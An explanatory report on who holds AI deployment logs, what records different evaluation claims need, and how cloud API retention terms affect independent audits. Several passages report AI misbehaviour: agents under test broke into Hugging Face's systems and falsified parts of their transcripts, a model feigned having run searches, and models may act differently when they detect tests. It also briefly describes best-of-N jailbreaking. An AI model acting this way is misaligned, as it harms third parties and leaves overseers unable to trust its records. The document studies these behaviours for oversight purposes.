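# Access to AI Deployment Logs and Its Effect on Independent Evaluation

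## What deployment logs contain and who holds them

When someone uses an AI system, software usually stores a record of the exchange. The simplest record is an interaction log, which contains the system's inputs and outputs, with times and identifiers. A deployment log is a fuller record of a system in use. It also includes the tools the system called, the model version that answered, the settings, the results of any safety filters, and any times a person overrode the output. Companies keep these records mainly to monitor their services, trace faults and catch misuse, while outsiders want them because they show how a system treated real people.

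NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes monitoring AI systems after release as crucial because their behaviour varies unpredictably. In 2025 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops with practitioners on the obstacles to such monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, by Rao, Keller and colleagues, reports the findings.

An evaluation is independent when the company under assessment does not control the evaluator's access, method or freedom to publish. This is difficult when the evaluation relies on logs, because the company often owns them. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, give the example of Waymo, the robotaxi company. Public databases in the United States count crashes of automated cars but not the miles driven, so they cannot be used to calculate a crash rate. A study with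 access to Waymo's mileage data, covering 7.14 million miles without a human driver, was able to compare the crash rate of its cars with that of human drivers. Because the study depended on Waymo's involvement, there is reason to want someone else to repeat it.

Whoever controls the logs can decide who carries out some evaluations but not all, because some need no logs. Lin and colleagues do not claim otherwise. To find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, for example, a tester needs the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts outside testers' access into levels. Records of customers' conversations are not among the items it lists for the deepest level, which are the model's internal activations and gradients, the ability to fine-tune it, its input and output classifiers, the design of the agent software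 around it, and more than 20 business days to work.

Access to a model lets a researcher query it or examine its workings, while access to its logs shows what it did when other people used it. For example, a bank's loan officers might consult an assistant built on a commercial model. A researcher with an account at the model's developer could send the model a thousand invented applications, change only the applicants' names, and see whether the answers change. This test would not reveal how the bank's real applicants fared, because their outcomes also depended on the bank's own instructions, lending rules and staff. The bank's logs could reveal that, but only for applications that people actually made.

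Outside assessors mostly work without log access. Most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Developers that grant more access tend to do so through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public.

The word "log" can also refer to a transcript of a benchmark test, as it does in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026). The paper recommends that developers routinely release these transcripts, with redaction and gated access for independent evaluators. That would help outsiders check test results, but it would not give them access to any customer's records.

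### One request, step by step

Suppose a loan officer asks the bank's AI assistant whether an applicant qualifies for a loan. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system under its own authority. The model provider, here Anthropic, usually runs its model itself and sells access through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. In this example, the model instead runs on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud platform through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from several developers. If a software firm built the assistant and sells it under its own name, that firm is the system provider and may keep its own records.

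The officer's question goes first to the bank's application, which adds text that the officer does not see before sending the question to the model. This text includes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions, and often documents retrieved by a search, such as pages of the lending policy. The model therefore receives far more text than the officer typed, and a record of the typed question alone cannot explain the answer.

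The bank can record all of this if its engineers set up the software to do so. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of the open standard OpenTelemetry, requires the type of operation and the name of the provider. It recommends recording the settings, the length of the text and the name of the model that answered. Recording prompts, outputs and system instructions is opt-in, with a warning that they may contain sensitive information. A bank that keeps to these defaults will know when each call took place and which model replied, but it won't have the text of the exchange.

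Other logs record the intermediate steps in handling a request. *OpenAI's Telemetry* (2025), a post in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, describes retrieval logs, which list each document the search found with its score and rank, and guardrail logs, which list the content filters a conversation triggered, the category of violation and the action that followed. A trace links the steps of a single request in order.

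On Bedrock, the request can leave two copies, one of which belongs to the bank. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* explains how a customer can have Bedrock write every request and response to storage in the customer's own account, along with the time, the model's identifier and the caller's identity. The bank then controls who reads that copy and when to delete it. But the feature is off by default, and even when it is on, it captures only calls made through one of Bedrock's entry points, so a bank that uses a different one gets no such log.

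AWS holds the other copy and uses it to detect abuse. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its successors, AWS keeps all prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may have people review them, according to its *Data retention*. For most OpenAI models, it does this only with traffic that an automated classifier flags, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Some customers obtain zero data retention, under which no copy remains after processing. For the rest, under some settings, AWS keeps data for safety review that the customer cannot retrieve through the usual interface.

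Anthropic, whose model wrote the answer, receives neither copy. AWS runs each provider's models in accounts that the provider cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. In June 2026, however, customers who wanted to use Claude Fable 5 had to let Bedrock send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS now labels that mode "legacy" and reviews the traffic itself, so the company an evaluator would need to approach changed before the end of the year.

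A bank that calls a model provider directly leaves a copy of the exchange with that provider. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people. These logs may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of OpenAI's classifiers. OpenAI generates the classifier outputs itself, so the bank's log lacks them unless OpenAI passes them on.

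The model may also need a fact that the prompt does not contain, such as the applicant's credit history. It then requests a tool call, and the application runs the query and sends the result back to the model in a second request. The credit bureau will probably log the query too. Sometimes the model provider's service contacts an outside tool server itself, so another company holds part of the record. OpenAI warns that data sent to an outside server falls under that server's retention policy.

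Finally the officer reads the recommendation and either follows it or overrides it. Neither AWS nor Anthropic can see that decision, and neither learns whether the applicant later repaid. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, make room for this late information in a standard record that they propose for hospitals. It has nine fields:

- a header with times and identifiers
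- the model and its version
- the user, which may be another program
- the target, such as the patient concerned
- the inputs
- internal artifacts, such as retrieved documents and reasoning traces
- the outputs
- the outcomes
- feedback from users

Software can fill in a log's early fields as the model runs. Data on outcomes may come much later and from other databases, and the link between a recommendation and what followed is often indirect.

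A pilot in an intensive care unit in Bern shows why it is useful to link a model's inputs and outputs to patient outcomes. The unit used a model named BEACON to warn of circulatory and respiratory failure, and over 114 days the log collected 223,840 records on 212 patients. Noori and colleagues found that BEACON's risk estimates fell as the time since a patient's last laboratory test increased from under 2 hours to over 22. This happened even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Bedside staff had little chance of noticing the fault, because all it did was keep an alarm from sounding. Comparing inputs, outputs and outcomes across many patients revealed it.

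### One holder, several holders, or a great many

A single company can develop, host and provide a consumer chatbot. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) notes that OpenAI does all three for ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore holds the conversation, the hidden instructions, the filter results and the model version. Users can see part of this. One user's July 2025 export of his ChatGPT data, described in an Asimov's Addendum post, contained his conversations, uploaded images, conversation identifiers and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, but not the measurements that OpenAI derives from such data. Businesses can delete their users' data through a compliance interface, but the interface doesn't cover what OpenAI logs internally for audit or security.

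No party in the API chain has the whole record. The bank knows who asked, what its system prompt contained and what the officer did with the answer. It does not see the provider's internal filters, and it knows the model version only by the name the provider reports. This is a weakness because the filters change and, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) observes, providers often update commercial models without notice. The cloud platform may hold traffic from thousands of customers, but only for a few weeks and without knowing the outcomes. The model provider knows which model it released but may see no traffic.

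*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts the information needed for monitoring after release into three kinds: data on how a model is integrated and used, on the use of particular applications, and on impacts and incidents. In the bank's case, the platform holds most of the first kind and the bank most of the second. The applicant, who never used the system, may hold the third.

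Legal responsibility for personal data can also be divided between developers and deployers. In *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, rejects the argument that a developer merely acts on a deployer's behalf when it uses the deployer's data to improve its own models. The developer is a controller for that use, which means it is itself legally responsible for how the data is used.

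Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. If the bank runs such a model on its own machines, it can keep the complete record, and it knows the model version because it holds the file. No outside company has a copy, so if the bank does not log, no record exists. If the bank rents servers from a cloud company instead, *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* still counts that company as a host that receives and processes usage data. A researcher studying one bank can ask that bank for its logs, but studying everything people do with a popular open-weight model would involve a great many small hosts, most of them unknown.

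### Who wants the records, and who should provide them

The deployer wants records to check that the system it pays for works. A user, or someone the system assessed, such as a loan applicant, wants to know what happened in one case. A regulator may need records of many cases to check whether a company obeyed the law. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* notes that user logs and audit trails can determine the outcome of a court claim for harm. Researchers look for patterns across many people and have the least bargaining power. The same paper, first published in 2024, reported that no model provider was known to have made its interaction data, or even privacy-preserving metadata about it, widely available.

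The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a US advocacy group, names three reasons companies have to refuse access to deployment logs. People type personal matters into these systems and do not expect strangers to read them, the data may show that customers use a product for unsavoury purposes, and competitors could use a model's outputs to copy it cheaply. Refusing for the first reason protects users, but refusing for the second mostly protects the company's reputation, so that reason deserves less weight. CDT considers all three concerns manageable and suggests, among other things, that companies let users donate their own chat histories to research.

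Even a company willing to help may not be the right one to ask for user data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists as an unsolved question how to allocate responsibility for providing access to this data along the AI value chain, the series of companies from model developer to deployer. According to the paper, when a deployer builds a product on someone else's model, it is unclear how a duty to give access would fit the division of information between the two companies. Disclosure by the developer might also reveal how the deployer uses the model, which may be a trade secret. The paper leaves the allocation to further work, but raises the question of whether secure multi-party computation could help. These cryptographic methods let several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their data.

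The bank example shows why a rule that puts the duty on only one company would fail. A duty on the model provider alone would produce no records, since Anthropic receives no traffic from Bedrock. A duty on the bank alone would produce the prompts, answers and overrides if the bank had switched logging on, but not the results of filters that run elsewhere. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, holds that developers and deployers should both be accountable. That is sensible, but an investigator examining a particular loan decision still needs to know which of them must keep the filter results, and for how long.

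## Deciding which records an evaluation needs

An evaluator who knows which company holds which records still has to decide what to ask for. Lin and colleagues argue for stating the claim first and then working out what evidence would support it, rather than starting from whatever records exist. Data that a company gathers for monitoring or compliance can serve that purpose well but mislead anyone who uses them to rank systems.

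Lin and colleagues use the example of California, where companies testing automated cars on public roads had to report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when the automated system stopped driving or the test driver took over. They describe four kinds of mismatch that can spoil a safety comparison based on the ratio of these two numbers. A disengagement is not a measure of safety, and a cautious driver who takes over early will raise the count. A car that drives more, or meets more complex traffic, has more chances to fail. Companies chose different routes and conditions. The reports also left out private roads, simulation and some testing outside the state, so the count depended partly on which testing the rules covered.

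Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract" that explicitly states the capability being evaluated, the outcome measured, the number of opportunities to fail, the conditions of use, how the records were produced and the comparison. Their position paper has one case study and leaves open how far the contract transfers to other fields, but the reasoning applies readily to the bank's loan assistant. A cloud platform that keeps only the traffic its classifier flags has records that are useful for catching abuse. Nobody could calculate a rate of bad loan advice from them, because the classifier doesn't look for it and the platform doesn't keep the other conversations.

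### Five claims and the records they need

| Claim | Minimum records | Would querying the model do? |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do X | The test transcript, with model version, prompt, settings, tools and scoring rule | Yes |
| The system fails at rate r in real use | A random sample of real conversations, the total they came from, and a definition of failure | Only with a representative set of real prompts, and then only as a forecast |
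| It treats groups differently | Real decisions, with group membership and the facts relevant to each decision | For the model's answers, yes; for what happened to people, no |
| It caused this incident | The full trace of that case, including tool calls and what people did | No, but re-running the case can test an explanation |
| It got worse after an update | Comparable samples from before and after, with the date of every change to model, prompt and filters | For the model alone, yes, if both versions are still available |

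One well-documented success is enough to show that a model can do something, and anyone with access to the model can try to repeat it. Failing to repeat it proves less, since a better prompt or more attempts might have worked. The records needed for such a claim are the tester's own, and testers rarely publish enough of them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) examined about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the report lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Publishing these settings would not expose customer data, so privacy is no reason to withhold them.

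A failure rate in real use depends on what people type, which a tester can only guess. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut conversations off after a user's message, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted the failures to forecast how often each type would occur. After the newer model's release, they compared the forecast with failures in its real traffic. Where a type of failure had become at least 1.5 times more or less common, the forecast correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts.

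The forecasts could also be badly wrong. In one fault, the model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations and later found it in 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between their re-run and the live service. So even a developer with the real prompts needs the real replies to check its forecast. An outsider with an API account can generate new replies but not the real prompts, and public collections of chats are a weaker substitute for those prompts.

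Real prompts also rarely look like tests, which is an advantage because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or ordinary use. It labelled only 5.38% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests.

Some harms are hard to study without real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, used a privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript often doesn't show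 what the user did next. Measuring actual harm would require records from outside the chat.

An evaluator can use invented loan applications to test a claim about how the model treats different groups. To test a claim about how groups of the bank's real applicants fared, the evaluator needs the bank's final decisions, including the officers' overrides, and each applicant's group. Many logs will not record the group, so even complete access to them may not be enough. The evaluator also needs facts such as income and debt, because differences in these could explain a gap in approval rates.

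Investigating an incident requires detailed records rather than a large number of them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside researchers could learn in six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and it supplied a fuller set of transcripts only after the researchers pointed out gaps. Records of a small part of the relevant activity were still missing.

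The agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the researchers evaluated, though always on a small scale. An investigator of such an incident therefore wants a second record that the system could not alter, such as the logs of the servers it contacted. Even a complete trace shows only what happened, so to say that the bank's assistant caused a wrongful refusal, an investigator must also show that the officer would otherwise have approved the loan.

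It is easy to misjudge the effect of a model update because rates of a behaviour also change between updates. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within the life of one model than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may come from system prompt changes and other adjustments that OpenAI made while the model stayed the same. Sharma and colleagues saw signs of disempowerment rise in Claude users' feedback data, particularly after May 2025, when Anthropic released two new models. They don't attribute the rise to either model, since the mix of people giving feedback may also have changed. An evaluator can avoid this problem by running the same prompts through both versions while both are available. Once either is withdrawn, the evaluator has to rely on saved outputs.

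### How far queries can replace access

Even when querying the model is enough, the evaluator still has to know how many queries to make and how much of the model's workings to ask to see. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether more of one resource can make up for less of another in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*. They point to the Hugging Face investigation, where the researchers had transcripts but could not query the main model.

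The method simulates an auditor by training a small neural network, called a probe, to answer an audit question. It varies how much access the probe has to the audited model, how many queries or transcripts the probe gets, and the probe's size, which represents computing power. Access starts with the model's final answer, then adds its numerical confidence, then its internal layers one by one. Plotting the probe's accuracy for every combination shows which ones do equally well, and so how much extra data would replace a given amount of access.

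The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. With reasonably large probes, going from few queries to many cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, probably because the gap is a property of the outputs, which an auditor can see without special access.

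In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. To detect this, the probe needed access to more than the final answers. Its score measured how well it separated manipulated answers from honest ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe that saw only the final answers stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it made. The score rose by 0.08 with access to the model's numerical confidence, by 0.06 with access to the last internal layer and by 0.05 with access to the first.

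The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. On the same scale, training on 3,000 transcripts without internal access gave a score of 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 the probe reached with 100 transcripts and one internal layer. With that layer and 3,000 transcripts, the probe reached 0.98. These scores apply only to the kind of lie the probe was trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on new kinds of lie, and more training data often lowered the score.

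Regulators should not copy these numbers directly into rules, because the first two tasks used tiny classifiers and synthetic data, and the lies in the third came from a benchmark. The more widely applicable finding is that the right mix of resources depends on the question. An auditor who is refused internal access may therefore still manage a good fairness audit, but should not trust answers that a developer has an interest in falsifying.

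Goyal and colleagues say their framework could include deployment logs as a resource, but they did not test them. Their "data" are mostly the auditor's queries or benchmark transcripts. Neither records real use, so there is no reason to expect logs to substitute for queries at a similar rate.

### How many conversations to read

Suppose a system handles one million conversations a month and fails seriously in 1 of every 10,000, or about 100 a month. An evaluator who does not know this rate reads 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no failures.

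If the failure rate is r, the chance that n random conversations contain no failure is (1 − r)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for r gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. An evaluator who finds no failures in 3,000 conversations can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. At a million conversations a month, a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 serious failures. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the limit is ten times the true rate, and about 74% of samples this size contain no failure.

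If 1 in 10,000 conversations contains a failure, an evaluator must read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, since (1 − 0.0001)^n = 0.05 when n is about 30,000. Finding one failure in that sample would still be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 1.2 million to 1 in 5,400. Estimating the rate to within about 20% takes roughly 100 observed failures, which in this example means reading about a month's entire traffic.

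Comparisons of rare failures need large samples too. If an update doubles the failure rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 235,000 conversations from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Comparisons of common outcomes need far fewer records. If the bank approves 60% of applicants in one group and 55% in another, about 1,500 applications from each group give the same chance of detecting the gap.

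Evaluators use automated graders because 235,000 conversations are too many to read by hand. The graders' mistakes matter most when failures are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. In the example, a grader that wrongly flags 1% of sound conversations would produce about 10,000 false alarms a month, against at most 100 real failures. Counting every flag as a failure would overstate the number of failures about 100 times. An evaluator therefore needs the text of flagged conversations to remove the false alarms, and a random sample of the others to find failures the grader missed.

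Flags can also reduce how much an evaluator has to read. Williams and colleagues suggest over-sampling conversations that are more likely to contain a failure and then correcting for the bias. Suppose a filter flags 10,000 of the million conversations, including 90 of the 100 failures. The evaluator reads every flagged conversation and 30,000 random conversations from the rest, and finds no failures in the random sample. By the rule of three, the 990,000 unflagged conversations contain at most about 99 failures, so the monthly total lies between 90 and about 190. This method requires the filter's result for every conversation, which a deployer often doesn't have.

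Even rarer failures call for other methods. Williams and colleagues warn that a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. Such a simulation would miss it about nine times in ten. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate responses in stages and repeatedly shift effort towards the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in the failure. This method estimates rare probabilities more efficiently than plain repetition. But it relies on the model's internal representations, which an ordinary API customer cannot see, and it does not measure how often people send the prompts that lead to the failure.

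### Why the total matters

An evaluator needs the total number of conversations as well as the number of failures, because incident reports alone don't give a failure rate. A hundred confirmed failures mean a rate of 1 in 10,000 if the system had a million conversations, but 1 in 100 if it had ten thousand. If failures double over a year in which traffic triples, the system has become more reliable even though it harms more people. The evaluator should ask for separate totals for each model version, product and group of users covered by the claim being evaluated.

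The measured rate of a problem also depends on whether an evaluation counts users or messages. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also said that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change the numbers significantly.

Totals are usually easy to provide. *SignalCount* (Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that estimates how many of a customer's records meet a plain-language description, such as patients who stopped a drug for a particular reason. The system gets the exact total number of records from the database and estimates the share that match from a random sample of at most 1,000. A company could likewise give an evaluator an exact count of conversations without showing anyone the text. If the company considers its traffic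 figures commercially sensitive, it could disclose them to the evaluator in confidence.

### When the company withholds some records

The calculations so far assume that the evaluator can sample from all conversations. If the company withholds a share m of them and the evaluator finds a failure rate p in the rest, the overall failure rate is (1 − m)p + mq, where q is the failure rate among the withheld conversations. Nobody outside the company knows q. It could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall rate lies between (1 − m)p and (1 − m)p + m.

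In the example, suppose the company withholds 20% of the month's million conversations, and the evaluator reads the other 800,000 and finds 80 failures, a rate of 0.01%. The true rate is then at least 0.008%, if the withheld conversations contain no failures, and at most about 20%, if they are all failures. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) gives the general result that, without further assumptions, the range is exactly as wide as the missing share. Collecting more data of the same kind does not narrow the range, because the new data will have the same gap. To show without further assumptions that the rate is below 0.1%, the company could withhold no more than about 900 of the million conversations.

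Analysts usually assume that withheld conversations are missing at random, and so resemble the rest, because it is implausible that all of them are failures. The economist Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible for data collected by passively observing a population, as logs are. It is especially doubtful here because a company with honest motives would withhold the most sensitive conversations, such as those about illness or suicide, and serious failures may be more common among them. Exclusions can also have more routine causes. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, API traffic, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They say their estimates best represent the remaining traffic.

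A company with a good reason to protect its records can still allow a useful measurement by giving the evaluator a small amount of controlled access. Suppose the evaluator may read 3,000 of the withheld conversations, drawn at random, in a secure room from which no copies leave. If none contains a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% for the failure rate in the withheld part. The upper limit for the whole system then falls from about 20% to 0.028%, while 98.5% of the withheld conversations stay private.

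A sample chosen by the company is an extreme case of withholding. If the company hands over 3,000 conversations out of a million, it has withheld 99.7% of them. If all 3,000 are clean, the true failure rate could be anything from 0 to 99.7%, whereas the same result from a random sample would suggest a rate below 0.1%. Even an honest company can produce a skewed sample, because its staff might pick conversations that are easy to anonymise. An evaluator can use such a sample to show that a kind of failure exists and to help define failure, but not to determine how often it happens.

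The evaluator should therefore control how the sample is drawn. SignalCount selects its sample by scrambling the record identifiers with a fixed seed, so that anyone who repeats the query gets the same records. An evaluator could adapt this method by announcing the seed only after the company has committed to a complete list of identifiers, so that the company can't steer the selection. The company could still leave conversations off the list, but the evaluator can check for that by comparing the list's length with a count from another source, such as the cloud platform that bills for the traffic.

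## What cloud API contracts let a customer see and keep

A deployer can give an evaluator only the records it made itself and those its contract lets it get from the provider. The contract also affects whether the provider still has a copy when someone asks. Terms differ between companies and between models sold by the same company, and several changed during 2026.

When a customer calls a model through an API, the provider may keep two kinds of data. OpenAI distinguishes abuse-monitoring logs, which it keeps to detect misuse, from application state, which it stores so that a feature can work. If the customer lets the Responses API, one of OpenAI's main interfaces, store an answer, the customer can fetch it for at least 30 days. A saved conversation stays until the customer deletes it. The abuse-monitoring log may contain the same text, but OpenAI keeps that log for its own enforcement, and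 the customer can't simply download it.

### Abuse monitoring and its two alternatives

OpenAI offers two alternatives to its default 30-day logs, and both require its approval. Under modified abuse monitoring, it leaves prompts and responses out of the abuse-monitoring logs, but its features can still store application state. Under zero data retention, it also does not store responses, even if the customer's software requests storage. Customers who choose either one become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies.

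Both arrangements protect privacy by leaving no copy that anyone could steal, misread or subpoena. For a bank handling income records or a hospital handling diagnoses, that is better protection than a promise not to look at a stored copy.

These terms make later investigations harder. Suppose a rejected applicant complains that the bank's assistant invented a debt. If the bank never switched on its own logging, the provider's copy may be the only record of the exchange. If the bank did log it, the provider's copy is still useful for checking the bank's log, because the bank has a stake in what that log shows. Under modified monitoring, the investigator may still find a stored response, but under zero data retention the provider usually has nothing to compare with the bank's version.

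Zero data retention also has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, regardless of the customer's retention arrangement. Under Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, even for a customer with zero data retention. The arrangement also doesn't cover some features. Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days, data from its code-execution containers for up to 30 days, and uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them. It does not block zero-retention customers from using these features, so a developer at the bank could create a stored record without intending to. An investigator who hears that a deployer has zero data retention should therefore ask which features it used and whether the provider flagged anything.

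OpenAI distinguishes customer content from "system data", such as usage statistics and billing information, which it collects to run the service. So a provider that has kept no customer content may still be able to supply the total number of requests.

### The terms, company by company

Anthropic's published terms leave some doubt about whether it keeps conversation content from its ordinary models. According to *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, it deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions for flagged content and legal duties. But *API and data retention* says it doesn't retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models, for which 30-day retention is compulsory. A customer who needs to know whether a copy exists should have the retention period written into its contract.

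Businesses that use Anthropic's applications, rather than its API, can get far more. Its Compliance API, for customers' own oversight staff, provides an activity feed going back six years. Transcripts of local sessions in Claude Code, its programming tool, are also available for six years unless the customer sets a shorter period. A bank could therefore have years of transcripts of its programmers' work in Claude Code, while the provider keeps traffic from the bank's loan assistant for a month at most unless something is flagged.

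On Amazon Bedrock, the customer chooses a retention mode, and each model requires a minimum mode. If the customer sets the mode to "none" and calls a model that requires retention, Bedrock rejects the call. The setting applies separately in each of AWS's geographical regions, so an investigator needs to know which region handled the request. Even under a permissive setting, AWS may not keep a copy. For example, it keeps nothing from Claude Opus 4.8, whatever mode the customer selects.

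Google Cloud keeps prompts that its abuse monitoring flags for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may assess them. This applies to Google's own models, except those it designates "Frontier" or "Advanced AI". Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt, and others can ask to opt out. Two banks could therefore use the same model in the same way but leave different records because their contracts differ. Prompt logging on Google Cloud is off by default for other companies' models. A guide by the vendor IntuitionLabs describes mandatory retention for the "Advanced AI" models, and fixed retention periods for two features that let a model draw on outside information.

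Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Azure under its own terms. In 2025 these terms allowed Microsoft to store prompts and outputs for up to 30 days for abuse monitoring and to have authorised employees review them. Microsoft, rather than OpenAI, held any stored copies. Approved customers could turn off both the storage and the review.

| Service | Provider's abuse-monitoring copy | Who may read it | Route to zero retention |
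|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts and responses, up to 30 days | OpenAI | OpenAI's approval |
| Anthropic API, ordinary models | At most 30 days; flagged content up to 2 years | Anthropic | Agreement with Anthropic |
| Anthropic API, strongest models | All traffic, 30 days; longer if flagged | Approved reviewers, for example after a flag | Special eligibility only |
| Amazon Bedrock | Varies by model: nothing, flagged traffic or all traffic, up to 30 days | AWS, where the model's terms allow review | A setting, or approval for models that require retention |
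| Google Cloud, most Google models | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days | Authorised Google employees | Opt-out request or Master Agreement, plus other settings |
| Azure, OpenAI models (2025 terms) | Prompts and outputs, up to 30 days | Authorised Microsoft employees | Microsoft's approval |

When one company resells another's model, the customer also needs to know which of them is the data processor. In data protection law, the processor is the company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf and under its instructions. For Claude, this depends on the product. Anthropic is the processor for its own API, for Claude in Microsoft Foundry (Microsoft's platform for AI models), and for Claude Platform on AWS. AWS is the processor for Claude on Amazon Bedrock. Google Cloud sells one version of Claude managed by Anthropic and another managed by Google, and the company that manages each version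 is its processor.

A bank that tells an evaluator it uses "Claude on AWS" could mean either of two services, and a different company holds the records for each. The name on the invoice isn't enough to tell which one it is. The evaluator should ask for the product name and the data processing agreement, and send any request for the provider's copy of the records to the company named in the agreement.

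### The 2026 dispute over retention

Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule on June 9, 2026, with the release of Claude Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5. The rule applied on every platform, even to customers who had zero data retention for older models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the rule exists because some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. A filter that checks each request separately and then discards it may miss the pattern.

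By default, Anthropic's staff could not read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flagged possible harm, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access.

Customers still objected. On Bedrock, the rule at first meant sending data to Anthropic, and InfoQ described the consequences. Anthropic became a sub-processor, a further company handling personal data, so regulated businesses had to revise contracts and data protection records. Health organisations that had a patient-privacy agreement with AWS did not know whether they now needed one with Anthropic too. European users worried that US authorities could demand the retained data. The data-sharing setting went live with the models, so security teams had no time to block it.

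*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI models, declined to carry out its verified tests of Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private test questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, published by DeepLearning.AI. Retention can therefore obstruct independent evaluation as well as help it. An evaluator may want the provider to keep other customers' traffic, but a secret test is less useful once the company being tested has a copy.

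The first Bedrock customers had access to the models for only three days. On June 12, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw the models from all users, citing a US export control directive. Fable 5 later returned, still subject to the retention rule.

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 19, 2026), OpenAI said it would continue to offer zero data retention for its most capable models and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer keeps its prompts and responses on infrastructure it controls, and automated software examines related requests together. When the software finds a risk, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity but does not see the text. The customer gets the full alert and can share the conversation if it wants to contest how OpenAI responds.

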